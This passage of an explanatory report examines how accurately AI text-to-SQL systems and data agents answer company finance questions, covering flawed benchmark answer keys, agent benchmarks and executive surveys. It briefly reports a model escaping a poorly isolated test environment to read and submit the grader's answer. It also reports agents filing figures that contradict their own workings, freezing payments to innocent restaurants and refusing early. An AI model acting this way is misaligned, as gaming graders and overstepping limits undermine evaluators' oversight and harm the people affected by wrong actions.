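*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, reports the top scores on the two main general leaderboards as of 24 September 2026. On Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions on Snowflake databases, the top score was 96.7%, up from 23.8% when the benchmark came out. On BIRD it was 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for people. Progress has been fast, as the top score on the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* was still 90.31% in May 2026.

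Kensho did not test the leading systems. On the May leaderboard, ReFoRCE, the strongest rival on Financials, scored 62.89% with OpenAI's o3 model, while CHESS, DAIL-SQL and DIN-SQL scored between 0% and 2.2% with the older GPT-4o. A leading system with a 2026 model might do much better on Kensho's data than the seven systems in the table, and could conceivably beat FLINT.

The benchmark data also differ from a company's private ledger, which has no public documentation. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that two-thirds of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions use public datasets from Google's BigQuery, and another quarter use sample databases. Tutorials and textbooks describe many of these schemas, so a language model may have learned them in training.

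BIRD also gives the model a hint with many of its questions. The project's page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, gives the example "The condition of the loans require the account type should be the owner", from which the model can infer the right filter. The page lists some systems' scores with and without these hints. In May 2024, an IBM system scored 67.86% with them and 57.13% without. Users don't normally supply such hints when they ask a question, such as a note about the intercompany column when a sales director asks for revenue.

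Access to the answers may raise scores too. XLANG Lab has published the correct results for all Spider 2.0 questions, and some of the reference queries, so developers can test their systems. It advises them not to train models on the queries, which could make the comparison unfair. Even without such training, a team that repeatedly adjusts its system against known answers will tend to fit the system to those questions.

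### Errors in the answer keys

A flawed benchmark can make a system look better or worse than it is, as the example ledger shows.

| Flaw | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reference query is wrong | The reference query counts drafts; the generated query leaves them out | Too low |
| Both queries contain the same mistake | Both count drafts | Too high |
| The question is ambiguous | One query uses the fiscal quarter, the other the calendar quarter | Usually too low |
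| Different queries happen to give the same result | The test quarter has no drafts, so counting them changes nothing | Too high |

The largest recent audit is Jin and Zhu's *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). They built an agent that runs trial queries against a benchmark's database and writes a report on each example. SQL experts reviewed every example the agent flagged, looked for similar errors elsewhere, and added errors found in an earlier audit. They found flaws in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8%) that have published reference queries.

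The percentages count examples with a problem in the question, the hint or the reference query, so they are not the share of wrong reference results. In a separate sample of 100 BIRD questions, the researchers corrected 48 examples and changed the reference query in 41.

More than half of the flawed examples in each benchmark involved a misunderstanding of the data or schema. Some of these mistakes closely resemble those that language models make. In one BIRD database, an event can have several budget rows, but three reference queries did not add them up. Four Spider 2.0 queries joined tables in a way that duplicated rows. Another four ended a date range at midnight at the start of the last day, which left out almost all of that day's records. In a ledger that stores the time of each entry, the same mistake would drop the often busy last day of the quarter.

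Jin and Zhu then scored 16 systems on the sample of 100 questions, before and after correction. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's wrong answers into right ones and 8.0 of its right answers into wrong ones, so the original answer key had understated the average system's accuracy by about eight points. CHESS gained a point on 12 questions where the researchers changed only the reference query, and on 11 of those its original query matched the corrected one.

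Some of these changes may be due to chance, because with 100 questions each answer is worth one percentage point, and systems with similar scores can easily swap places. The researchers also reworded 19 questions, and some systems may have improved because the new wording was clearer. A company's staff will still ask vague questions, so the corrected scores may be too optimistic for them.

A score of 96.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow is odd if so many of its published examples are flawed. The audit used the August version, and an update to the reference queries on 29 October 2025 may have fixed many of the errors. Some flaws also leave the expected result unchanged. If neither explains the score, a system could have reached it only by reproducing the mistakes in the answer key. The audit doesn't cover the updated version, so it can't show which explanation is right.

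BIRD's human score of 92.96% also needs caution, because it measures how often data engineers and database students agreed with the answer key. If the people who wrote the reference queries had similar training, both groups may have made the same mistakes. BIRD's final test questions are secret, so outside researchers cannot check this directly.

### An earlier audit of BIRD's banking data

In a project with the Swedish bank SEB, Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues (2024) examined the part of BIRD closest to finance, a database of a bank's loans, cards, accounts and transactions. Their paper, *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, reports flaws in 52 of the 106 questions (49%) and errors in 22 of the reference queries. Many of the other flaws were spelling mistakes or vague wording, which the researchers did not consider entirely undesirable because real users also write such questions.

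The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, on the original and corrected questions. MAC-SQL came first on the originals. When they corrected only the reference queries, it fell to joint last, behind GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt. When they corrected the questions as well, every system improved. In Jin and Zhu's sample, by contrast, MAC-SQL rose from 14th place to fifth after correction. The size and direction of the change depend on the system and on what the auditors corrected, so a company cannot allow for errors in the answer key by adding a few points to a published score.

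Wretblad and colleagues ran each test only once, and their database holds a bank's customer records rather than a company's general ledger. But even though the database has only eight tables, about one in five of its reference queries was wrong, so writing correct queries for financial data is evidently hard for people too.

### When the test data hide a mistake

Klopfenstein and colleagues looked for accidental matches using SpotIt, software that considers only databases with at most five rows per table. The paper's introduction gives the resulting fall in accuracy on BIRD as 11.3% to 14.2%, but the detailed results show falls of 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The falls were 10.2 to 14.3 points when the researchers also ran the other systems' queries on each database they had found.

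Only part of that fall reflects mistakes by the systems. For CSC-SQL, the top system by ordinary execution accuracy, SpotIt found differences in 207 queries that had passed. The researchers inspected 50 of these and blamed the generated query in 26% of them and an ambiguous question in 10%. In most of the rest, the reference query was at fault. If the sample is representative, about 54 of the 207 queries were wrong. That is 3.5% of BIRD's 1,533 development questions, so accidental matches would have inflated the system's score by about three or four points, much less than its 13.5-point fall.

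The true figure could be somewhat higher, since SpotIt could not analyse about 5% of the queries and searched only small databases. It could also be lower, since some of the databases SpotIt found may contain combinations of records that never occur in practice. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, the check lowered GPT-5's measured accuracy from 42.2% to 36.3%, although the software could analyse only half of the relevant queries.

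Agreement between systems was a useful sign of a faulty reference query. On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed the ordinary test but differed from the reference query. The reference query was faulty in 31 of these cases, and the systems were at fault in only two. On another 294 questions, CSC-SQL and at least eight of the other nine systems failed the ordinary test. If most of those reference queries are also faulty, even a perfect system could not score much above 80% on BIRD's development questions. This ceiling is the researchers' conjecture, and they did not inspect the 294 questions individually.

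### What a company can infer about its own ledger

Kensho's results are the best published guide for a company whose database uses unexplained codes and unwritten conventions. They suggest that a general system, given only the schema, could get half or more of the questions wrong without showing an error message. A system that experts have prepared for that database might still get 15% to 35% wrong, depending on whether harmless differences count as errors. These figures are for a 2025 model, and newer models may do better. The 96.7% score on Spider 2.0-Snow is a poor guide, because a private ledger lacks most of the features that make that benchmark easier.

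Even Kensho's data differ from a ledger. They describe other companies' published results and deals, so the questions do not test whether a system leaves out draft entries or intercompany sales. The researchers acknowledge that all 359 questions have an answer in the database, whereas staff sometimes ask for things the company has never recorded. Kensho also removed duplicates from its log, so each question counts once. In a company, a few questions may account for most of the use, and the error rate staff experience depends heavily on whether the system gets those right.

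A company can get a better estimate by testing a system on its own questions. Kensho's experts needed about half an hour for each evaluation question, including two or three rounds of review, so 100 questions would take about 50 hours. Review is worth the time because auditors have found many errors in published answer keys. Software can help with the review. Jin and Zhu's agent cost 44 cents per BIRD example, and experts confirmed 83% of the errors it reported.

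The test data matters as much as the questions. If a quarter has no drafts or intercompany sales, a query that fails to filter them out can still return the right total. In six of their examples, Jin and Zhu added records to the test database so that the wrong query would return a different result from the correct one. A company could do the same in a copy of its ledger, for instance by adding a draft sale of 1,234,567, which would be easy to spot in a total.

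A small test gives only a rough estimate of a system's accuracy. If a system answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions runs from about 71% to 87%. If it makes no mistakes on 50 questions, its true error rate could still be almost 6%.

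## Do agents that carry out whole finance tasks do better?

BIRD and Spider 2.0 score a system on one final query per question. Before answering a question about first-quarter revenue, an agent could list the status codes in the ledger, find out which one marks drafts, and compare its total for a closed quarter with the published accounts. In principle, these checks could catch most of the mistakes that produce a silent error.

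Recent tests show that agents do better when they carry out whole tasks, and the best one now exactly rebuilds most of the finance and marketing tables it is asked for. But agents still finish many tasks with a wrong figure, and the same agent may give a different answer when it repeats a task.

### What changes when a model can explore, check and act

Finance staff already use such agents. OpenAI says its finance team is among the teams that use an internal agent, which combines knowledge of the company's tables with wider company context and a memory that carries over between questions. In September 2026, OpenAI launched a data agent for customers. Kerner (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that the product draws on chat messages, dashboards, data warehouses and files, and can carry out follow-up actions through connected tools. OpenAI published no benchmark for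 the product.

A coding agent can run tests to see whether its code works. Hex, which makes data-analysis software, points out that analytics has no test suite. A data agent therefore has to think of its own checks and decide what to do when two figures disagree.

### How much of the work the best agents complete

Tomitsuka and colleagues at the company TextQL published the agent benchmark Argo-Bench in October 2026. It uses a simulated food-delivery company in New York. The simulator generated 81 million orders for 2024, along with courier pay, payments to restaurants and balanced ledger entries. The researchers exported these records to a warehouse of 235 tables, modelled on Oracle's E-Business Suite. They withheld the simulator's record of what happened and used it to mark the agents' answers. This avoids most of the errors that annotators make when they write answer keys by hand, although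 the researchers still had to correct one key and reword one prompt.

The 210 tasks include reporting balances, rebuilding the tables behind dashboards, forecasting costs and closing fraudulent accounts. Agents can use SQL and Python, and submit figures or actions instead of a query. A task counts as solved if the agent's submission scores at least 95 out of 100. The table shows five of the 14 models, each at the highest reasoning effort tested.

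| Model | Tasks solved | Average score | "Fin." | Dashboards | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 | 90.0 | 84.6 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 | 75.6 | 54.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 | 85.8 | 71.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 | 87.1 | 63.4 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5% | 17.3 | 57.0 | 21.5 | 2.5 |

The paper does not define "Fin.", but the column most likely covers accounting tasks that involve reporting past values, such as balances and reconciliations. Many such tasks give partial credit for each correct row or figure. An agent that reports 12 monthly figures and gets one wrong scores about 92, so an average of 90 does not mean 90% of the reports were error-free.

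The dashboard scores are easier to interpret, because a table earns 100 if every value is right within a small tolerance and 0 otherwise. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore got roughly 85% of these tables completely right. One task asked for the company's margin per order in each month of 2024. Agents had to work out from the ledger entries how the company spread membership fees and courier pay top-ups across orders. Four of the 14 models produced the right table at one or more effort levels.

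The share of tasks solved understates how well the best models report past figures. Seventy-two of the tasks require a forecast, which must be nearly perfect to score the 95 points needed to count as solved. The researchers' own reference solution to one of these tasks scored 94.

However, the warehouse is unusually tidy, with no foreign currency, no retired tables and no figures that disagree between tables. The consultants who helped design it said this was the biggest difference from their customers' systems. The researchers say the benchmark compares agents and does not estimate how they would perform on a real company's data.

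Agents do worse on month-end close tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Mercor, an AI evaluation company, built with the finance software company Ramp. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks about ten invented companies, with each company's records frozen at the end of a month. An agent might have to reconcile two records, post supplier bills, explain a variance from budget or calculate an accrual (a cost the company has incurred but not yet recorded). It has to find an average of 7.5 files per task, and a language model marks its answer against about 14 pass-or-fail criteria.

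In the results from July 2026, the best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. An accountant would still have to find and fix the work that failed the others. On 58% of the tasks, no model met every criterion in any attempt. Agents would probably score higher on ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly. The marking seems reliable, as the language model that did it agreed with the experts on 97.1% of the criteria they checked.

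### Sound methods applied to the wrong data

Tomitsuka and colleagues ran the 14 models at up to four levels of reasoning effort, 47 combinations in all. They found that in many failed runs, the model used a reasonable method but started from the wrong record or measured the wrong thing.

One task was to determine whether discount offers had paid off, with separate figures for members of the company's subscription programme. The data warehouse records each membership twice, as a contract with start and end dates and as a billing history. When a member's card is declined, the benefits continue for seven days and then stop, but the contract stays open for about two more weeks. Only three of the 47 runs correctly identified who was a member when each offer went out. Another 24 relied on the contract dates, and seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars.

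The more careful version of this mistake overstated the number of offers sent to members by less than 1%. But because some groups of members were small, it changed the measured benefit of an offer by as much as $3,610 per 1,000 messages. For one offer, it switched the result between a gain and a loss.

Another task was to count the location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The app reports every half hour while a courier is waiting for work, but the warehouse keeps only the hourly reports. In 46 of the 47 runs, every monthly count was off by more than 1%. GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but filed the count anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to reconstruct the missing reports, but its result was 48.7% too high. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its highest effort, produced the only passing run by finding the missing half-hourly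 reports and adding them back.

A third task, closer to everyday finance, was to calculate how many dollars in payments to restaurants the company had withheld, and for how many days. GPT-6 Astra correctly used the date of each payment, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the date it cleared the bank. Their totals for the year differed by 7.3%, but a check against the year-end balance would not have caught the error, because the two models' figures for that balance matched to the cent.

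The wording of a question can cause such failures too. When a prompt asked about orders turned away because kitchens were full, none of the 47 runs answered correctly. After the researchers clarified that the platform, not the restaurants, had refused these orders, 18 did.

Benchek and colleagues found a similar pattern in 74 low-scoring runs by their three best models. Reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and no failure came from misusing a tool. For example, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular purpose, because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. When the researchers ran eight of the models in software designed to resemble Ramp's own, with extra safeguards and helper agents, average scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

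### When an agent checks its own work

All three runs that correctly identified the members checked their list against another record, the orders on which the company had given a member benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol first used a rule based on the contract dates. It then found 1,057 orders in one day from supposed members who had received no benefit, so it discarded the rule and started again.

Other runs made the same comparison and still filed the wrong table. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its second-highest effort, found 1,363 such orders and traced them to customers whose payments had failed. It tried two rules and kept one, though about a thousand orders contradicted each. Claude Opus 5.5, at the same effort level, checked only whether the customers who received benefits were on its list. Almost all were, but this check cannot find customers listed by mistake. Similarly, checking that a revenue total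 includes every posted sale does not show whether it also includes drafts.

Two records can also agree because both are wrong. In a practice task from the accounting benchmark, a law firm wanted to reconcile the costs it had paid on clients' behalf and expected to recover. Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of zero in both the general ledger and the supporting record, and reported that the ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense, so the fees were missing from both balances. The agent had not opened the document that made the fees recoverable.

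An agent's final figures can even contradict its own workings. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, gave six models invoices, bank statements and other documents from invented businesses. Each model had to write the journal entries and then report a closing balance sheet. The researchers measured accuracy in two ways:

| Measure | What the researchers compare with the correct balance sheet |
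|---|---|
| Reported balance sheet | The figures the model states |
| Replayed balance sheet | The figures that result when software posts the model's own entries to the opening balances |

DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the model reported the correct one in only 6.7%. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. The best model reported the correct balance sheet in 46% of cases. The models include GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer ones may do much better. The problem is easier to avoid in an interface where the database does the arithmetic, but it can still arise when an agent combines the results of several queries in a written report.

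The researchers then had software show the models how far each section of the balance sheet differed from their own entries, without revealing the correct figures. After one revision, accuracy on reported balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families. However, the feedback made smaller models 13 to 52 points worse at identifying documents that contradict each other, perhaps because it encouraged them to make the figures agree. Almost a third of the benchmark's cases contain such contradictions, and the correct response is to report them instead of producing a balance sheet.

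When Gemini 3 Flash wrote an entry with the right accounts and amount, it still cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Stricter instructions about citations reduced that rate by only 1.4 points.

### The same question, asked again

A finance team needs an agent that gets the same task right every month, so a single successful run is weak evidence. Benchek and colleagues had each model attempt every task eight times. They report pass@8, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt met every criterion, and pass^8, the share on which all eight did.

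If an agent has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

```
Pass@8 = 1 - (1 - p)^8
Pass^8 = p^8
```

| Chance of success on one attempt | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 16.8% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43.0% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 92.3% |

An agent with a 90% chance of getting each month right would therefore complete eight months without a mistake less than half the time. On a real benchmark the chance of success varies from task to task, so the researchers count the results directly instead of using these formulas.

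Muse Spark 1.1 had the best Pass@8, at 21.5%, or about 34 of the 160 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best Pass^8, at 2.6%, or about four tasks. Pass^8 is a strict test, because eight perfect attempts at an average task means meeting about 110 criteria without a miss. But Pass@8 is too generous as a guide to everyday use, since a user who received eight different reconciliations would not know which one was right.

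*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, a 2026 study from the online marketplace Thumbtack, examined how consistently an agent answers questions about a real company's data. The researchers asked the agent 50 business questions three times in each of two configurations, Fast and Reasoning. They do not name the models. For each of the 300 runs, they kept a trace, which is a record of how the agent produced its answer.

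Reasoning, the stronger configuration, used different tables or changed its interpretation of the query between runs on 41 of the 50 questions. On another eight, only the values changed, and one question was fully stable. Changes in tables or interpretation do not necessarily produce wrong answers, because two tables can hold the same information and lead to the same result. Some of the changed values could also reflect new data. ClickHouse, a database company, avoids this problem in its own benchmark by running the same questions against the same state of the warehouse, which a live system cannot guarantee.

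The choice of table matters even when the figure looks right. One of the study's finance questions asked how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. In a typical run, the Reasoning configuration chose a plausible revenue table, and its headline figures were within about 0.3% of the expected ones. But it didn't use the table that the company's finance expert had specified as the official source. It also didn't split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project, which the expert had asked for to show why revenue had changed.

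A difference of 0.3% would rarely affect a business decision. But nothing in the answer shows that the figures came from another table, and the two tables may differ more in another quarter. Someone who later tries to reconcile the figure with the accounts will find a difference they cannot easily explain. The agent used a non-official table in 15 of the 30 finance runs in this configuration and skipped the expected breakdown in 27. It avoided every table the experts had expressly prohibited.

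Runs can also agree on a wrong answer. In the task about location reports, 29 of the 47 runs returned the same count for January, 13,575,751, which was 6.6% too low. With the original wording of the question about full kitchens, 27 runs reported 12,580 orders for January and the other 20 reported 1,531, but the correct number was 5,811.

### Forecasts and decisions

Argo-Bench also asked agents to forecast figures such as courier pay, and to give a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. Across 4,553 forecasts, the ranges contained it only 44.8% of the time. Seasonality doesn't explain the whole problem. Some forecasts were for December, and the agents had no data from an earlier holiday season, but in other months their ranges still contained the true value only 44.7% of the time. In those months, the range from a simple forecast that assumed no change contained it in 21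 of 32 cases, or 66%. A budget that relied on the agents' ranges would have left too little room for error.

When an agent makes a decision, it can also pursue the wrong goal. The simulated company paid couriers bonuses so that it would need less surge pay, which it offered when couriers were scarce. One task was to decide where to cut $9.6 million of these bonuses. GPT-6 Astra did a careful statistical analysis and cut the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of work. Its plan lost $86,281, whereas cutting every bonus by the same share would have saved about $402,000. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out that the bonuses were meant to reduce surge pay and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million.

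Both plans met the budget, so a manager who checked only the size of the cut would have accepted either. The savings depend on the simulator's assumptions about how couriers respond. When the prompt explained what the bonuses were for and pointed to an experiment in the data, the average score across all runs rose from 18.5 to 61.7.

Mistakes are more serious when the agent can act on them. In a fraud task, agents had to find restaurants that colluded with customers to claim refunds, then freeze payments to those restaurants. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made 16 attempts at the two widest versions of the search. In 11 of them, they froze payments to all ten guilty groups but also to between 50 and 71 innocent restaurants. In one version, GPT-6 Astra identified the ten groups without freezing payments to any innocent restaurant at its lowest and second-highest effort levels, but not at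 its other two.

Access can itself be a problem. In an early round of testing, Gemini 3.8 Flash got out of a badly isolated test environment three times, found the program that marked the task and submitted the answer it read there. Tomitsuka and colleagues discarded the round and isolated the agents properly.

### What stronger models have fixed

Stronger models give up far less often. In the Thumbtack study, the Fast configuration refused early in 73% of runs and returned real data in 21%. The Reasoning configuration refused early in 0% and returned real data in 73%, but it took almost three times as long, averaging 119 seconds, and reached its tool-use limit in 16% of runs.

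Errors increased along with the number of answers. Runs with implausible figures rose from 3 to 16, and runs in which the answer contradicted the query's result rose from 8 to 11. If all of these errors occurred in runs that returned real data, the share of those runs with contradictions fell from about 25% to 10%, but the share with implausible figures rose from about 10% to 15%.

Newer models also use the database better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved three times as many tasks on Argo-Bench as Claude Sonnet 5, and its dashboard score rose from 21.5 to 54.1. More reasoning effort helps the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 32.6 at low effort and 59.5 at the highest. At the highest effort, each task cost about $4.71 for the model and 82 cents for the warehouse. But making more model calls doesn't guarantee a higher score. Muse Spark 1.3 made three times as many calls per task as Claude Opus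 5.5 and averaged only 20.7.

A better model still has no access to a company's unwritten rules. In *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026), an agent answered 107 real business questions. Given only table definitions, it got 32% right. Asked how much of the sales pipeline a conference had influenced, it confidently gave a figure 4.4 times too high. With metric definitions taken from analysts' past queries and checked against the warehouse, it got 83% right. Access to past SQL also changed the ranking of models, and an open-weight model that had started eight points behind finished ahead. The test covers one team's questions, but it suggests a company could gain more from supplying its own definitions than from changing models.

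Building a financial model in a spreadsheet remains difficult even for recent systems. MBABench 2.0 has 101 such tasks, written by experts. The highest pass rate that Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%, for OpenAI's Astra working in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The same model in ChatGPT passed 7.9% of the tasks, as did Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

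## How does a wrong figure reach a business decision, and what does it cost?

Suppose the sales director accepts an answer of 1,090,000 for first-quarter revenue when the correct figure is 940,000. The error does no harm until somebody uses the figure. The director might paste it into a spreadsheet, a colleague might copy it into the monthly management report, and the finance chief might quote it to the board. Each could catch the mistake, but each usually knows less than the previous person about where the figure came from.

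### From the chat window to the accounts

| Where the figure goes | What could catch the error | What often goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | The user opens the query or knows roughly what to expect | Nothing yet, if the product keeps the query |
| Spreadsheet | A colleague compares the total with the ledger | The query, its filters and the time it ran |
| Dashboard | The dashboard's owner reviews the saved query | The definition behind the label "revenue" |
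| Management report | Finance staff compare the figure with the closed accounts | Which figures came from the accounts and which from a query |
| Board paper | A director asks why revenue grew | The exact amount, once the author rounds it to "1.1 million" |
| Forecast | Staff compare the forecast with later results | The original figure, which survives only as a growth rate |
| Loan-covenant test | Staff read the definition in the loan agreement | The difference between the lender's definition and the query's |
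| Published statement | Closing checks and the external audit | The link between a sentence in the commentary and its source |

Most of the information about how the answer was calculated disappears when the director first copies it. A spreadsheet formula stays in its cell, where a reviewer can read it, but a pasted answer is only a number. Nobody who opens the spreadsheet later can see that the query had no intercompany filter.

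The total also depends on when the query is run. If the director ran it on 2 July, before the accountants had posted the last June entries, the same query would return a different total on 20 July. A colleague who noticed the difference could easily blame it all on late entries and never look for a missing filter.

A dashboard saves its query, so staff can correct the error in one place. Until they do, the dashboard repeats the error at every refresh, and regular users get used to the wrong revenue figure.

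Someone may have already explained the figure by the time it reaches the board. A director may ask why revenue grew by 13.5%, and the sales director may credit a new campaign. The board could then approve a larger campaign budget because of growth that never happened.

Forecasts can make the error bigger. Revenue in the previous quarter was 960,000, so a forecaster who assumes that the latest growth rate will continue gets these results:

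| | Correct figure | Wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | 940,000 | 1,090,000 |
| Growth from previous quarter | −2.1% | +13.5% |
| Forecast for next quarter | 920,000 | 1,238,000 |
| Forecast four quarters ahead | 864,000 | 1,812,000 |

The first-quarter figure is 16% too high, but the next quarter's forecast is 34% too high, because the error affects both the starting level and the growth rate. The forecast for four quarters ahead is more than double what it should be. Few forecasters would assume without question that one quarter's growth will continue for a whole year, but any method that gives weight to recent growth will carry some of the error forward.

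A loan covenant is a condition that a borrower must keep meeting, such as a minimum revenue or a maximum ratio of debt to profit. If the company's loan requires external revenue of at least 1,000,000 a quarter, the correct figure falls short and the wrong one passes. The company would then tell its lender that it had met the condition, and would lose time in which it could have asked for a waiver. A breach may allow the lender to demand early repayment.

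A wrong chat answer is less likely to end up in the published financial statements than in a press release or the commentary around the statements. Accountants build the statements from the ledger and check them at each close, and auditors examine the other material less closely. If the error is serious enough, the company may have to correct what it has published.

### How likely is a report to contain an error?

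A monthly report might contain 20 figures. If each has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then:

```
P(at least one wrong figure) = 1 - (1 - e)^20
```

With a 5% error rate, the result is 64%. If a reviewer catches half the errors, the error rate falls to 2.5% and the result to 40%.

| Error rate per figure | Without review | If review catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
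| 1% | 18% | 10% |
| 5% | 64% | 40% |
| 15% | 96% | 79% |

The 15% row is close to Kensho's best result on its company financials when its researchers counted answers with harmless column differences as correct. At a 5% error rate, reviewers would have to catch almost nine in ten errors to bring the chance of an error below 10%.

An old experiment suggests that wrong figures are hard to catch in review. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to look for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. Students working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. Groups of three would have found about 95% if each student's misses were independent, so the students must have tended to miss the same errors.

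The same may happen to a figure on its way to the board. If three people in turn each caught half of the remaining errors, the chance of at least one wrong figure in the report would fall from 64% to 12%. But if all three only look for implausible numbers, the second and third will catch few errors that the first missed, because 1,090,000 looks as plausible to them as it did to the first.

### When one wrong definition affects every figure

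Figures in the same report are rarely independent. Many of them, including the total, growth rate, profit margin and regional sales, may use the same definition of revenue. In an extreme case, all 20 figures depend on one definition that has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| | Independent errors | One shared definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a report contains a wrong figure | 64% | 5% |
| Average number of wrong figures across all reports | 1 | 1 |
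| Average number in reports that contain any | 1.6 | 20 |

The shared definition makes an error less likely but harder to notice. Suppose the company has two sales regions and the interface counts intercompany sales as revenue throughout.

| | Correct | Wrong definition |
|---|---|---|
| Northern region | 420,000 | 500,000 |
| Southern region | 520,000 | 590,000 |
| Total | 940,000 | 1,090,000 |
| Gross margin, with costs of 600,000 | 36% | 45% |

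A reviewer who adds up the regions will find that they match the total in both columns. The higher margin also fits the apparent growth in sales. If only the total were wrong, the regions would add up to 940,000 and the reviewer would see a gap of 150,000.

To find the shared error, the reviewer needs a control total, an independently known figure such as one from the closed accounts. Asking the same interface another question won't help if the model uses the same definition again.

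### How the errors compare with people's own

Companies made mistakes with figures long before they had language models. Powell, Baker and Lawson (*Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, 2009) audited 50 spreadsheets that organisations were using and found errors in 0.9% to 1.8% of the formula cells, depending on how they defined an error.

That is much lower than the error rates of these interfaces, but it is a rate per formula, and one result can depend on many formulas. If a result depends on 20 formulas, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18%. But in a follow-up study of 25 spreadsheets, the same researchers found that many errors had no effect on the figures, although some substantially changed important ones.

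The studies also used small samples, Panko tested students instead of accountants, and all of the research predates language models. It doesn't show how often a human analyst would get the revenue question wrong, which is the comparison a company would need. Someone who builds a spreadsheet may also choose the wrong definition of revenue, and an auditor who looks only for faulty formulas would miss the mistake.

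### What executives report

Most of the evidence from companies comes from surveys. In August 2026 the reporting-software company Workiva published a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. According to *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 84% of the executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, and 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members.

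The 84% combines the 45% of executives who were "very" confident in AI output in an annual report with the 39% who were only "somewhat" confident, according to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*. Practitioners were less confident, at 76%, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*.

An executive who has seen one error reach the board may still believe, perhaps correctly, that most AI output is accurate. The executives' confidence is therefore compatible with the errors they reported, although Accounting Today considers it probably false because so many of them reported errors. If all the executives answered both questions, as few as 10% of them may have both expressed confidence and reported an error.

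The 26% is also easy to misreport. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, says internal auditors caught these mistakes before they reached outsiders or the board, the opposite of Workiva's wording. The share also varies by country, and was 21% in the Australian results that Mitchell (2026) reports in *Australian executives trust AI despite audit error findings*.

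In October 2026 the finance-software company Datarails published a survey of 270 finance chiefs and other finance leaders. They worked for US organisations with more than 1,000 employees and at least $100 million in annual revenue, and answered online in July. All of them already used AI in finance, so the results say nothing about how common its use is. Bacudo (2026), in *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds*, gives these results:

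| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Most common frustration is confident answers based on the wrong data | 65% |
| Team members got materially different outputs from the same prompt and data | 56% |
| Trust AI to produce board-ready reports without human review | 5% |
| Trust AI to handle the month-end close without oversight | 4% |

The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap between the 5% in this survey and Workiva's 84%. Someone can be "somewhat confident" in an AI's output without being willing to take responsibility for whatever it puts in an unreviewed board report.

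Neither survey measures how often interfaces return wrong figures. Workiva's 26% is a share of executives, not of reports or answers. An "AI error" could be a wrong revenue total, a badly worded sentence or a false reference. Confident answers "based on the wrong data" could come from a wrong query or from an outdated file that an employee uploaded to a chatbot. Bacudo reports that 93% of the Datarails respondents' teams used Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that people use for much more than database questions.

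The figures could be too low, because an executive whose auditors never looked for AI errors would have none to report. KPMG (2026) found that only 29% of organisations track where their use of AI fails. The figures could also be too high, because both sponsors sell software that they present as a remedy for unreliable data, and they may have chosen questions that make the problem look large.

In a third survey, reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work but can CFOs trust it*, 86% of finance chiefs said their team had encountered inaccurate or hallucinated data while using AI for finance tasks. That figure includes errors nobody relied on. It may be higher than Workiva's 26% because people catch many errors before the board sees them, but the surveys used different samples and questions, so the gap doesn't measure how well review works.

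### Why confirmed incidents are hard to find

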